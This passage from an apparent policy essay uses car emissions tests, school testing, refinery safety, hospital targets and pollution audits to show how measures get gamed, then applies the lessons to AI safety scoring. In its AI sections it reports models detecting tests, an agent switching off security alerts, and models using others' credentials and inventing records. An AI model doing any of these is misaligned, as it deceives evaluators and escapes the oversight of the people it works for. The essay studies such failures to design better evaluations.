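The European Union set mandatory limits on new cars' carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions in 2009, after about ten years of slow progress under voluntary commitments. Manufacturers had to meet targets for the average emissions of the cars they sold, measured in a laboratory. Laboratory tests make results comparable because every car follows the same sequence of speeds under controlled conditions.

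The official CO₂ figures improved quickly, and manufacturers met their 2015 target two years early. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared these figures with fuel records and road tests covering about 1.3 million cars. In 2001, cars on the road emitted about 8% more CO₂ than the official figures indicated, and by 2017 they emitted 39% more. Tietge and most of the other researchers worked for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation.

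The official average fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2017, a fall of 30%. With the excess added, average emissions on the road fell from about 184 grams to 165, or only about 10%. Roughly two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur on the road.

Drivers who choose to keep a fuel diary may be unusual, which could distort the size of the gap in any one year. Tietge and colleagues argue that this would not produce the rising trend they found in all their samples. An earlier edition of their research found that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing new cars with the test in mind. The researchers also say that the exaggerated claims created an uneven playing field between manufacturers, which a common test is partly meant to prevent.

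A more realistic laboratory test began to replace the old one in 2017. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, so researchers no longer depend on volunteers. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used readings from about 8 million cars and found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2023 emitted 19% more CO2 than their official values. The new test is therefore much closer to real driving than the old one, though the gap has slowly begun to widen again.

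| New cars | Fall in official CO₂ | Estimated fall on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2001 to 2017 | 30% | About 10% |
| All, 2018 to 2023 | 28% | 15% |
| Excluding zero-emission cars, 2018 to 2023 | 16% | 1% |

Much of the remaining error comes from plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. The official calculation greatly overstates how much people drive them on electricity. On average, those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. A manufacturer can therefore lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids. In an invented example, a company sells only petrol cars with an official value of 140 grams, then replaces half of them with plug-in hybrids officially rated at 30. Its official average falls by 39%, to 85 grams. If both kinds of car exceed their official values by the amounts Díaz and colleagues found, its average on the road falls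 by only 5%.

Unlike this company, which would have broken no rule, Volkswagen cheated. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States contained software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. In ordinary driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that damage people's health. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure.

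The official laboratory tests could not have revealed this, because the cars passed them. The ICCT had commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesel models both on the road and in a laboratory, and the two sets of results didn't match. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, CARB, credits this work with prompting the official investigation, after which Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

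More than one company made diesel cars with high NOx emissions. Between 1992 and 2014 the European Union repeatedly tightened its NOx limit for diesel cars, from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. Yet ICCT's *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018), which measured the exhaust of passing cars from the roadside, found almost no reduction in diesel cars' real NOx emissions across four successive versions of the standard, from Euro 2 to Euro 5.

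Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on the road. The effect was large, according to *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The centre tested 117 cars on the road. Most of the diesels approved under the old rules emitted far more than their limits, in some cases several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road-test limits, although these were looser than the laboratory limit. They were at first 2.1 times as high, so a diesel could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre and pass.

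The centre helped develop the road test, so it has an interest in the test's success. But TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) reports that roadside measurements across Europe, which manufacturers could not prepare for, showed a similar improvement. It also reports that all manufacturers had been involved in the excessive diesel emissions.

The same carmakers responded differently to two reforms made in the same year. Real NOx emissions fell sharply after regulators began to check them on the road. Regulators still use laboratory values to judge compliance with the CO₂ targets, and those values still overstate the improvement. The method of testing may not explain the whole difference, because the two pollutants also differ in other ways, including the cost of reducing them.

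### School tests

School testing is the closest parallel to equalising safety scores, because one of its aims was to close gaps between groups of students. In the 1990s several American states began to reward and punish schools according to their students' results on a statewide test. The common test was supposed to hold every school to the same expectations, including schools that had long neglected poor and minority students.

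Texas became the best-known example. From 1994, students in the state took the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills in reading and mathematics in most years of school. They had to pass it to graduate, and the results counted in teachers' and principals' evaluations. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". The state's education commissioner said Texas had been able to "close the gap in achievement" between minority and majority students.

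*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test given to a sample of students across the country. Schools have little reason to prepare for the national test, because it carries no rewards or penalties and produces no scores for individual schools or students.

Texan fourth graders in 1998 did better in reading than those in 1994 on both the state and national tests. On the state test, the gain was between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the students' ethnic group. On the national test, it was 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, similar to the improvement in the rest of the country. In mathematics, fourth graders' gains on the national test were substantially larger than the national average but much smaller than their gains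 on the state test. Eighth graders' gains were only slightly larger than the national average.

The two tests differed even more on the gap between white students and students of colour. The gap was fairly small and shrinking fast on the state test, but Klein and colleagues found that it was very large and increasing slightly on the national test.

Test preparation may explain part of this. Teachers in low-performing schools reported preparing their students for the state test more often than teachers elsewhere, and those schools tended to have many poor and minority students. Hours of practice on one test's style of question would raise these students' scores most and so close the measured gap, but would also leave them less time than other students for other lessons.

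The state test may also have been too easy to record further improvement by the strongest students. If they already answer nearly every question correctly, everyone else will appear to catch up.

A gap in pass rates can shrink even without gaming or an easy test, which is why Klein and colleagues compared average scores instead. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages 0.8 standard deviations apart, and 73% of one group and 42% of the other pass. If every student then improves by one standard deviation, the pass rates rise to 95% and 79%. The gap in pass rates falls from 31 points to 16, but the gap in average scores stays the same. The same could happen with AI developers if a regulator reported only the share of each company's models that met a minimum score.

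Critics objected that the national test covers somewhat different skills, that students may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result, and that the comparison used different years for the two tests. The years matched for reading but differed for mathematics, where the national results ran from 1992 to 1996 and the state results from 1994 to 1998. Low motivation would lower national scores, but it would hide an improvement only if students' effort declined over time.

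Researchers have found a similar pattern in school testing. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that Kentucky's fourth graders had gained about three-quarters of a standard deviation in reading on the state's test in two years but had made no gain on the national test. Jacob's later study of several states, *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation even though the states' testing systems were quite different.

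Some of the best evidence of what schools did comes from Chicago, which introduced high-stakes testing in 1996. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* explains how the economist Brian Jacob used results going back to 1990, and results from other Midwestern cities, to separate the policy's effect from existing trends. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2005) found that the policy raised scores, mostly because students tried harder and learned skills specific to the test. They made no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam. Teachers also placed more students in special education, held more students back a year and spent less time on science and social studies.

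Some gains were real, however. Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein and his colleagues worked, had reported a few months earlier that Texas outperformed states with similar students on the national test. The two reports, which Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes as seemingly contradictory, asked different questions, since a state can have good results for its population without improving as fast as its own test suggests. In 2011, Jacob and Thomas Dee found that No Child Left Behind, a federal law that extended high-stakes testing to every state, had raised fourth graders' mathematics results on the national test, but not their reading results.

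In Florida, schools that improved on the high-stakes test also tended to improve on a low-stakes one. This is encouraging, but it cannot rule out score inflation. If practice had added an extra ten points to every school's high-stakes score, the two sets of results would correlate just as closely.

### The Texas City refinery

Oil refineries have many small accidents and, very occasionally, an enormous one. Personal safety means preventing falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, while process safety means keeping flammable and poisonous materials inside the equipment to prevent fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

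American employers record injuries under common federal definitions and report them as a rate per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year, so companies can compare sites of different sizes. BP paid close attention to this rate at its refineries, where it had been improving. In 2004, the rate at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, was well below the industry average.

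On 23 March 2005, workers there were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped liquid into a tall tower for hours without letting any out, while faulty instruments and alarms failed to warn them how full it was. The tower overflowed into an old venting system, which released the liquid into the open air. The resulting vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. All 15 were contractors in or near temporary trailers close to the unit.

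The injury rate did not reflect earlier warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the same venting system had released flammable vapour several times before. Three workers had also died at the refinery in 2004, the year of the low injury rate.

On the Board's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. It found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five. BP had put real effort into personal safety, and the panel did not accuse it of faking its injury figures.

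The injury rate failed more because it didn't measure the risk of a major accident than because anyone gamed it. Handrails, gloves and careful driving prevent most injuries, but keeping a tower from overflowing takes working alarms, regular inspections and the replacement of outdated equipment. Two refineries with the same injury rate could differ greatly in all of these. The low injury rate may also have done harm by reassuring managers who would otherwise have looked more closely, although investigators can easily overestimate how clear the warnings were once they know the outcome.

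The example of one refinery shows that a site can measure frequent, minor harms honestly and usefully while neglecting a rare, catastrophic one. Estimating how often low injury rates accompany poor process safety would take records from many sites over many years.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The organisations in these cases had considerable control over their own numbers. Large banks calculated their own risk weights, and BP counted its own injuries. Carmakers knew exactly what the laboratory test involved, and Texan teachers gave their own students a state test whose questions were very similar to the previous year's. AI developers have similar control over the safety results they publish.

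In each case, the problem came to light through evidence that the organisations had little reason or opportunity to influence, such as drivers' fuel records or a test with no stakes. For cars and schools, this evidence was available while the official figures were still improving, because pollution and learning happen every day. For large banks and Texas City, people recognised the weakness of the measure only after the disaster. Everyday harms from AI, such as bad advice or fraud, resemble pollution because they happen often enough to provide evidence early, while a major cyberattack or a loss of control over a model would be more like the Texas City explosion.

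Texas City is also a warning against focusing on safety results because they are easy to count. A model's refusals of ordinary harmful requests are easy to count, much as injuries are, but the count gives little evidence of whether a company could contain its most capable agents, which was the problem in the summer of 2026.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often common measures fail, since they are well known partly because they went wrong. They also include no comparison in which regulators set no standard. Some of the improvement in both cars and schools was real, and there might have been less of it without a common measure.

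AI is harder to check than these industries in some ways. There are only a handful of leading developers, compared with thousands of schools and millions of cars, so researchers are much less able to separate a standard's effect from chance. Developers may also replace a model before anyone has collected enough evidence about it. A language model may detect a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. AI also has no equivalent of the national school test, because the developers hold most of the records of how people use their models.

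AI is easier to study than banking in one respect. Researchers can rerun a model with and without a sign that it is being tested, as peralice did with the two Fable models, but they can't rerun the 2008 crisis with different capital rules.

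## Other industries in which the measure and the outcome improved together

The failures in banking, car testing and schools don't show that every target fails. People often cite four cases as successes: hospital waiting times in England, deaths after heart surgery in New York, restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles and sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations. Researchers still argue about the waiting times and the surgery deaths, and a reanalysis has undermined the restaurant hygiene case.

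### Hospital waiting times in England

In 2000 the British government promised to end very long waits for planned treatment in England's National Health Service (NHS). It set a maximum wait of 18 months by March 2001, then lowered the limit in steps to six months by December 2005. The government published each hospital's results and could dismiss the managers of hospitals that missed the limits. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that 12 hospital organisations got the lowest rating in 2001 and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

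Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt this system, so it offers a comparison. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, measured how waits changed in England between 1997 and 2004 and subtracted the change in Scotland. On this measure, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days.

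Their yearly estimates imply these waits, in days:

| | 1997/98 | 2003/04 |
|---|---|---|
| England, average | 97 | 82 |
| Scotland, average | 70 | 79 |
| England, 90th percentile | 290 | 217 |
| Scotland, 90th percentile | 177 | 214 |

The gap in 90th-percentile waits between the two countries almost disappeared, but about a third of the narrowing came from longer waits in Scotland. Someone who judged progress by the gap alone would have counted those longer waits as an improvement.

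Much of the estimated benefit also comes from the increase in Scottish waits. Over the first four years of the targets, English waits at the 90th percentile were on average about 21 days shorter than before, while Scottish waits were about 34 days longer. The estimated benefit of 55 days is the sum of these two changes. Attributing all of it to the targets assumes that English waits would otherwise have grown as Scotland's did. This is plausible, because trends in Wales and Northern Ireland were similar to Scotland's, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the targets. By the final year, the fall in English waits was impressive even without this assumption.

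English hospitals shortened waits without treating fewer people. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, and Propper and colleagues found no effect on emergency admissions or length of stay. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and by 2.1 points among heart attack patients. The targets may not have caused these falls, since death rates at English hospitals under more pressure to cut waits did not differ significantly from those at the rest. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the targets did no widespread harm than that they saved lives.

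Hospitals did manipulate their lists to some extent. Patients stopped counting towards the target if a hospital suspended them as unready for treatment or removed them from the list. Propper and colleagues found that when the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter, removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more. Some removals may have been legitimate, because lists can include people who have died or had treatment elsewhere. But others may have left patients without hospital care, which would not show up in death rates among treated patients.

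The comparison with Wales also favours the targets. Wales set limits on waiting times but did not punish hospitals for missing them, and people there thought that hospitals that missed them got extra money. Besley and colleagues estimate that in a typical English hospital, the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets eliminated waits beyond each limit. The nine-month target cut the number of patients waiting between nine and 12 months by 67%.

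At first, hospitals achieved this partly by making other patients wait longer. The number of people waiting between three and nine months rose, and Besley and colleagues estimate that without this reshuffling the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year. Propper and colleagues found no evidence of reshuffling, but their test of whether urgent patients waited longer was inconclusive because England and Scotland had begun to diverge before the targets began.

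### How hospitals gamed the targets

Gwyn Bevan, who worked on the comparison with Wales, had earlier helped to document the gaming in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), which collected evidence from inspectors, auditors and doctors. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to meet the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. Staff also turned trolleys into "beds" by moving them into hallways.

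In the most serious example, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Official figures also differed from what patients reported. In 2004/05, hospitals recorded that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain the 19-point difference. Bevan and Hood accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but argue that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine because the government did not systematically audit the data.

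Later research on the four-hour target found a large benefit despite the gaming. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that from 2004 hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours, a share later reduced to 95%. Many patients left just before the deadline. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used this cluster of departures to estimate what would have happened without the target. They found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients and treated them more intensively, but the evidence suggested that the shorter waits caused the fall in mortality.

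*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, describes the same research. It reports that the chance of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7% among affected patients, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. So a cluster of results just inside a limit can accompany a real improvement, even though Bevan and Hood had listed this same cluster as a sign of gaming.

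Other recorded improvements may not have been real. The official wait for an operation began when a specialist put the patient on the list, so a hospital could shorten it by adding patients later. *Disclosing Total Waiting Times for Joint Replacement* (Marques, Noble and colleagues, 2014) reconstructed patients' histories for the three years before surgery. Official waits fell sharply between 2006/07 and 2008/09, but the total time patients spent waiting in specialist care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in preparation before joining the list. The study covers one kind of surgery in later years, so it does not overturn the comparisons with Scotland and Wales. But those comparisons also used the official starting point, so they could have missed the same problem.

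### Death rates after heart surgery in New York

In 1989 New York State began to collect detailed data on coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. It then published death rates for hospitals and later for individual surgeons. A hospital that takes very sick patients will have more deaths even if its surgeons are excellent, so the state adjusted for this:

risk-adjusted rate = (actual rate / expected rate) × statewide rate

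The expected rate is the rate the state would predict from the patients' ages and illnesses. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported the results in 1994.

| | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% |
| Expected death rate | 2.62% | 3.54% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% |

The risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%, but the actual rate fell by only 21%. The rest of the improvement is real only if patients had become sicker. Hospitals themselves recorded patients' illnesses, and Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in 1995 that some conditions, such as chronic lung disease, had become much more common in the records soon after reporting began. Hospitals may have been exaggerating, or they may have started to record illnesses they had previously overlooked.

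Some hospitals used the data to improve. At St Peter's Hospital in Albany, about a quarter of emergency bypass patients died in 1992. Staff began stabilising these patients before operating, and none died the following year. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths after bypass surgery among elderly patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that the state's surgeons were turning patients away.

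David Dranove and colleagues (2003) reached a much less favourable conclusion, that publishing death rates had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. If surgeons refuse the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery falls even if nobody receives better care. The researchers therefore followed all elderly heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published these rates, whether or not the patients had surgery, and compared them with patients in other states. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

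Both findings could be correct, because surgery can become safer for those who receive it while others who need it go without. Surgeons have a strong reason to avoid risky cases when deaths are rare. Bevan and Hood put the death rate at about 2%, so a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year would expect two deaths, and a third would raise the published rate from 2% to 3%. They also mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons were reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who had the most to gain.

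### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

From January 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display a grade of A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Their study became standard evidence for public ratings.

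Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more data and better methods, and the effect on illness disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades began, so illness was already unusually high there. When the researchers applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

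The grades may still have prevented some illness. If restaurants caused half of all cases and the grades prevented a tenth of those, total cases would fall by 5%, which researchers could easily miss among ordinary year-to-year changes. But the evidence that scores rose is much stronger than the evidence that fewer people fell ill.

### Sulphur dioxide from power stations

Sulphur dioxide from burning coal damages people's lungs and causes acid rain. American rules before 1990 relied partly on measurements of air near the ground, and some power companies met them by building taller chimneys, which spread the pollution over a wider area. A 1990 law instead limited the total amount that power stations could emit. Each station received emission allowances, which it could use, save or sell, and had to install monitors that measured the sulphur dioxide in its chimneys.

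According to the EPA, which ran the programme, emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 10.2 million in 2005 and 5.2 million in 2010. Rain samples collected away from the power stations confirmed the improvement, with sulphate levels falling by roughly 40% in the eastern United States over about two decades.

The companies ran the monitors themselves, but had to test their accuracy regularly. If a monitor stopped working for long, the company had to report a high estimate of the missing emissions, so it gained nothing by leaving the monitor broken. A company that emitted more than its allowances covered automatically paid $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation. An allowance for a ton usually cost $100 to $200 in the programme's first decade, so it was far cheaper to comply, and almost all companies did.

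Emissions would have fallen somewhat without the law, because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming more attractive. Ron Chan and colleagues (2018) estimated that in 2002 trading caused $2.4 billion more in health damage than if each power station had kept to its own allocation, because emissions moved to the more crowded eastern states. The monitors measured tons accurately, but the harm from each ton depended on how many people lived downwind.

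The programme never required power stations to have equal emissions. It reduced the total while allowing large differences between them to remain.

### Five features compared

| Case | How close the measure is to the harm | Who records it | How often the harm occurs | Independent check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital waits | Very close, but part of the wait is left out | Hospitals | Daily | Occasional audits and patient surveys | Managers can lose their jobs |
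| Heart surgery | Very close for patients who have surgery | Hospitals | In about 2–4% of operations | State audits and insurance records | Damage to reputation |
| Restaurant grades | Indirect | County inspectors | Often, but rarely traced to a restaurant | Hospital records | Lost customers or closure |
| Sulphur dioxide | Very close, apart from location | Automatic monitors | Continuously | Accuracy tests and rain samples | Automatic fine |
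| AI safety scores | Mostly indirect | Developers and outside testers | Varies from daily to never yet | Limited | Mostly damage to reputation |

The evidence of real improvement is strongest for sulphur dioxide, which did well on every feature, and weakest for restaurants, where the measure was least direct. Four cases are too few to work out how much each feature matters, particularly since they were chosen because they are well known.

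A strong penalty makes organisations respond, but does not determine how. Hospital managers threatened with dismissal treated more patients but also altered their waiting lists, and Chicago's schools faced serious penalties too. Independent checks limit the manipulation of records, but an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, showed that it also matters who pays the checker.

New York's experience suggests that even a direct measure of harm can mislead if organisations choose which cases count. An AI developer could similarly submit its safest model for testing while customers mostly use another.

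AI safety scores have some of the useful features. Gray Swan and FAR.AI record the results of their own attacks on models, and those tests are fairly close to the harm of misuse. Company grades are further from any harm and rely more on developers' own accounts. Neither kind of score has a good independent check from real use.

The hardest feature to change is how often the harm occurs. A regulator with access to the records could count everyday harms such as fraud, much as the NHS counts waits, but none of the four cases involved a catastrophe that had never happened.

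Penalties for poor AI safety scores are still weak, which limits both the pressure to improve and the temptation to cheat. Governments could strengthen them quickly, for example by refusing to buy from low-scoring developers. In England the threat of dismissal came before any systematic audit of the waiting lists, and strong penalties for AI developers could also come before any systematic audit of their scores.

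## Designing measures that stay tied to risk

Most of the ways a score can stop reflecting risk have known remedies, but all have drawbacks and some make other problems worse. A regulator has to choose what to count, which questions to ask, where else to look for failures, who checks the results and how to penalise developers that cheat.

### Separate floors instead of an average

Suppose a developer scores 90 for refusing dangerous requests, 90 for honesty and 20 for controlling its own agents. Its average is 67, so a regulator who requires an average of at least 65 will treat it the same as a developer that scores 67 on all three tests, and pass both. If the regulator instead requires at least 60 on every test, the first developer fails until it raises its score for controlling its agents to 60. The summer 2026 grades show a milder case of a low score within a higher overall one. Anthropic's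 overall C+ included a D+ in the domain that covers control of models in internal use.

An average also lets developers choose the cheapest way to raise their score. If gaining a point on honesty costs a tenth as much as gaining one on controlling agents, a developer that needs a higher average will work on honesty. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures, each covering one dimension and acting as a check on the others, because a model can improve sharply on one dimension while getting worse on another. They support this with argument and analogy, but don't compare developers scored on an average with developers scored on separate measures.

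Separate floors produce more false alarms. If a safe developer has a 5% chance of failing any one test through bad luck, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests. Letting developers retake each failed test once cuts this to about 2.5%. But if a developer that should fail a test has a 20% chance of passing by luck, the retake raises that chance to 36%, so the regulator has to decide whether it is worse to fail safe developers or pass unsafe ones.

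The floors also need not be equally high. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

In their example, an older Anthropic model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, so it failed about twice as often on the hateful requests. Because people also make those requests more often, the formula gives about 69 hate failures and 11 self-harm failures per million requests of all kinds. A regulator would still have to decide how much worse one kind of failure is than the other, and benchmarks seldom help with that. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 had levels of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for them.

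### Secret and changing questions

Keeping questions secret is a defence against tuning, and Gray Swan already does this. An assessor can also measure tuning by splitting a set of questions at random, publishing one half, keeping the other secret, and comparing the scores. If developer B's model answers 95% of the public half safely and 80% of the secret half, with 500 questions in each, the 15-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

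Test questions become harder to keep secret as they are used, however. An assessor who tests a closed model through the developer's service sends the questions to the developer's computers, and so needs a promise that the developer won't keep them. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from a leak, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare, because a fall from 85 to 80 could mean a worse model or harder questions. Assessors can repeat some questions every year to check, but those questions then become the most valuable ones to steal.

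New questions do not help if the test as a whole no longer tracks the harm. Gasser and colleagues therefore want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that it expires unless someone shows that it still works. Such a clause would have forced car regulators to defend the old fuel test long before 2017. It would also give companies a regular opportunity to get rid of a good test they disliked.

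Secret tests can reduce accountability, because a company that fails can't check whether the questions were fair and the public has to trust the assessor. But only the current questions need to be secret. An assessor can publish its method and its retired questions, show a developer the items it failed once the round is over, and let an outside statistician inspect the rest. These steps solve most of this problem for ordinary harms. For biological weapons, even the retired questions may be too dangerous to publish, so the public would have to trust the people who have seen them.

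Keeping test questions secret also does not stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, because it can do so without having seen the questions before.

### Pairs of harmful and harmless requests

A tester can catch a model that refuses almost everything by writing requests in pairs that share a topic and much of their wording but differ in purpose. For example, one person asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and another asks how to gas a neighbour with them. The model passes the pair only if it answers the first person and refuses the second.

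A model that refuses every request passes no pairs, and neither does one that reacts to a word that appears in both requests. A model that refuses at random with probability r passes r(1 − r) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.

A pair score should not replace the two separate rates, though. In the earlier example, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones tied with a model that refused 90% and answered 88%. If the two halves of each pair are independent, the first model passes 69% of pairs and the second passes 79%, so the second ranks higher even though it complies with ten times as many harmful requests. Setting a minimum for each of the two rates avoids this.

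Experts need time to write good pairs, and some subjects may have no clean pair. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could ask the same question about a virus.

### Looking in more than one place

Even a well-made test covers only the risks its designers thought of. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks cover only known, predefined risks. On 3 December 2026, OpenAI described how it combines fixed tests with observation of real use and adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave.

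Fixed tests are the best of these for comparing models, because every model gets the same tasks. They can show that a new model makes a mistake that earlier models had stopped making.

Observation finds mistakes that nobody would have thought to test for. OpenAI describes an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next. Rare failures also take a long time to appear. If researchers watch a million independent conversations and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three per million. At 100 million conversations a month, that allows up to about 300 failures a month.

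In an adversarial audit, the auditing agent changes the task, watches the response and tries again. OpenAI's audits have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. An auditor can search for disasters that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Finding a failure after 10,000 deliberate attempts shows that it is possible, but not how often customers would encounter it. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the auditor tried. If developer A's auditor had ten times as much computing power as developer B's, A could look worse for that reason alone.

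The methods are most useful when the results of one are used to develop another. OpenAI has turned both confirmed audit findings and failures in real use into fixed tests. In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and built tests from them. It says that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. A score needs this kind of evidence because it connects a better result to a better outcome. However, this is OpenAI's description of its own success, and tests built from past incidents can't cover a new kind of failure.

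### Who pays the auditor

All three methods can mislead if the people who run them want a particular answer. The best evidence for this comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

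Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% did. Suspiciously many readings were just under the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system's main problem was not that it had attracted dishonest people.

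The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. This is rare evidence that more honest measurement can itself reduce harm, although the regulator already had the power to punish plants.

The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A central fund without repeat measurements might have achieved much less. AI evaluation could use both. A second team can rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model, which costs far less than sending engineers up a chimney to repeat a measurement. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body outside the industry could assign the evaluators.

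At present, evaluators and developers mostly arrange evaluations between themselves. The evaluator METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work still has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

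### Making gaming unprofitable

A company that cares only about money will not game a score if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone detects the gaming, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Suppose B can gain $50 million in sales by training its model on leaked questions. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $500 million. If repeat tests raise the chance to 50%, anything above $100 million is enough.

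Raising the chance of detection is usually the better way to meet the condition. B may not have $500 million, and a fine larger than it can pay adds no deterrence. Smaller fines also reduce the cost of false accusations. If an honest developer has a 1% chance of being falsely accused, its expected loss is $5 million with a $500 million fine and $1 million with a $100 million fine.

But detecting violations achieves little if the regulator doesn't punish them. In another experiment in Gujarat, run over the same period as the audit experiment, Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the regulator inspected a group of plants, and compliance rose only slightly. They thought the extra inspections were poorly targeted. The regulator reserved its expensive penalties for extreme violators, and inspectors who visited plants at random found fewer of these than inspectors who followed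 their own suspicions.

AI developers now risk lawsuits as well as their reputations. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on his claim. But if a company is penalised for every incident it finds and reports, it can avoid penalties by not looking. It is safer to punish concealment more heavily than failure. The sulphur dioxide programme did something similar by assuming high emissions for any period without readings. An AI regulator could likewise count a missing test result as a fail, which would remove the advantage of publishing only good results.

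The deterrence condition applies only to gaming that somebody chooses, because a fine can't deter a lucky result or a model's recognition of a test.

### How deep an audit goes

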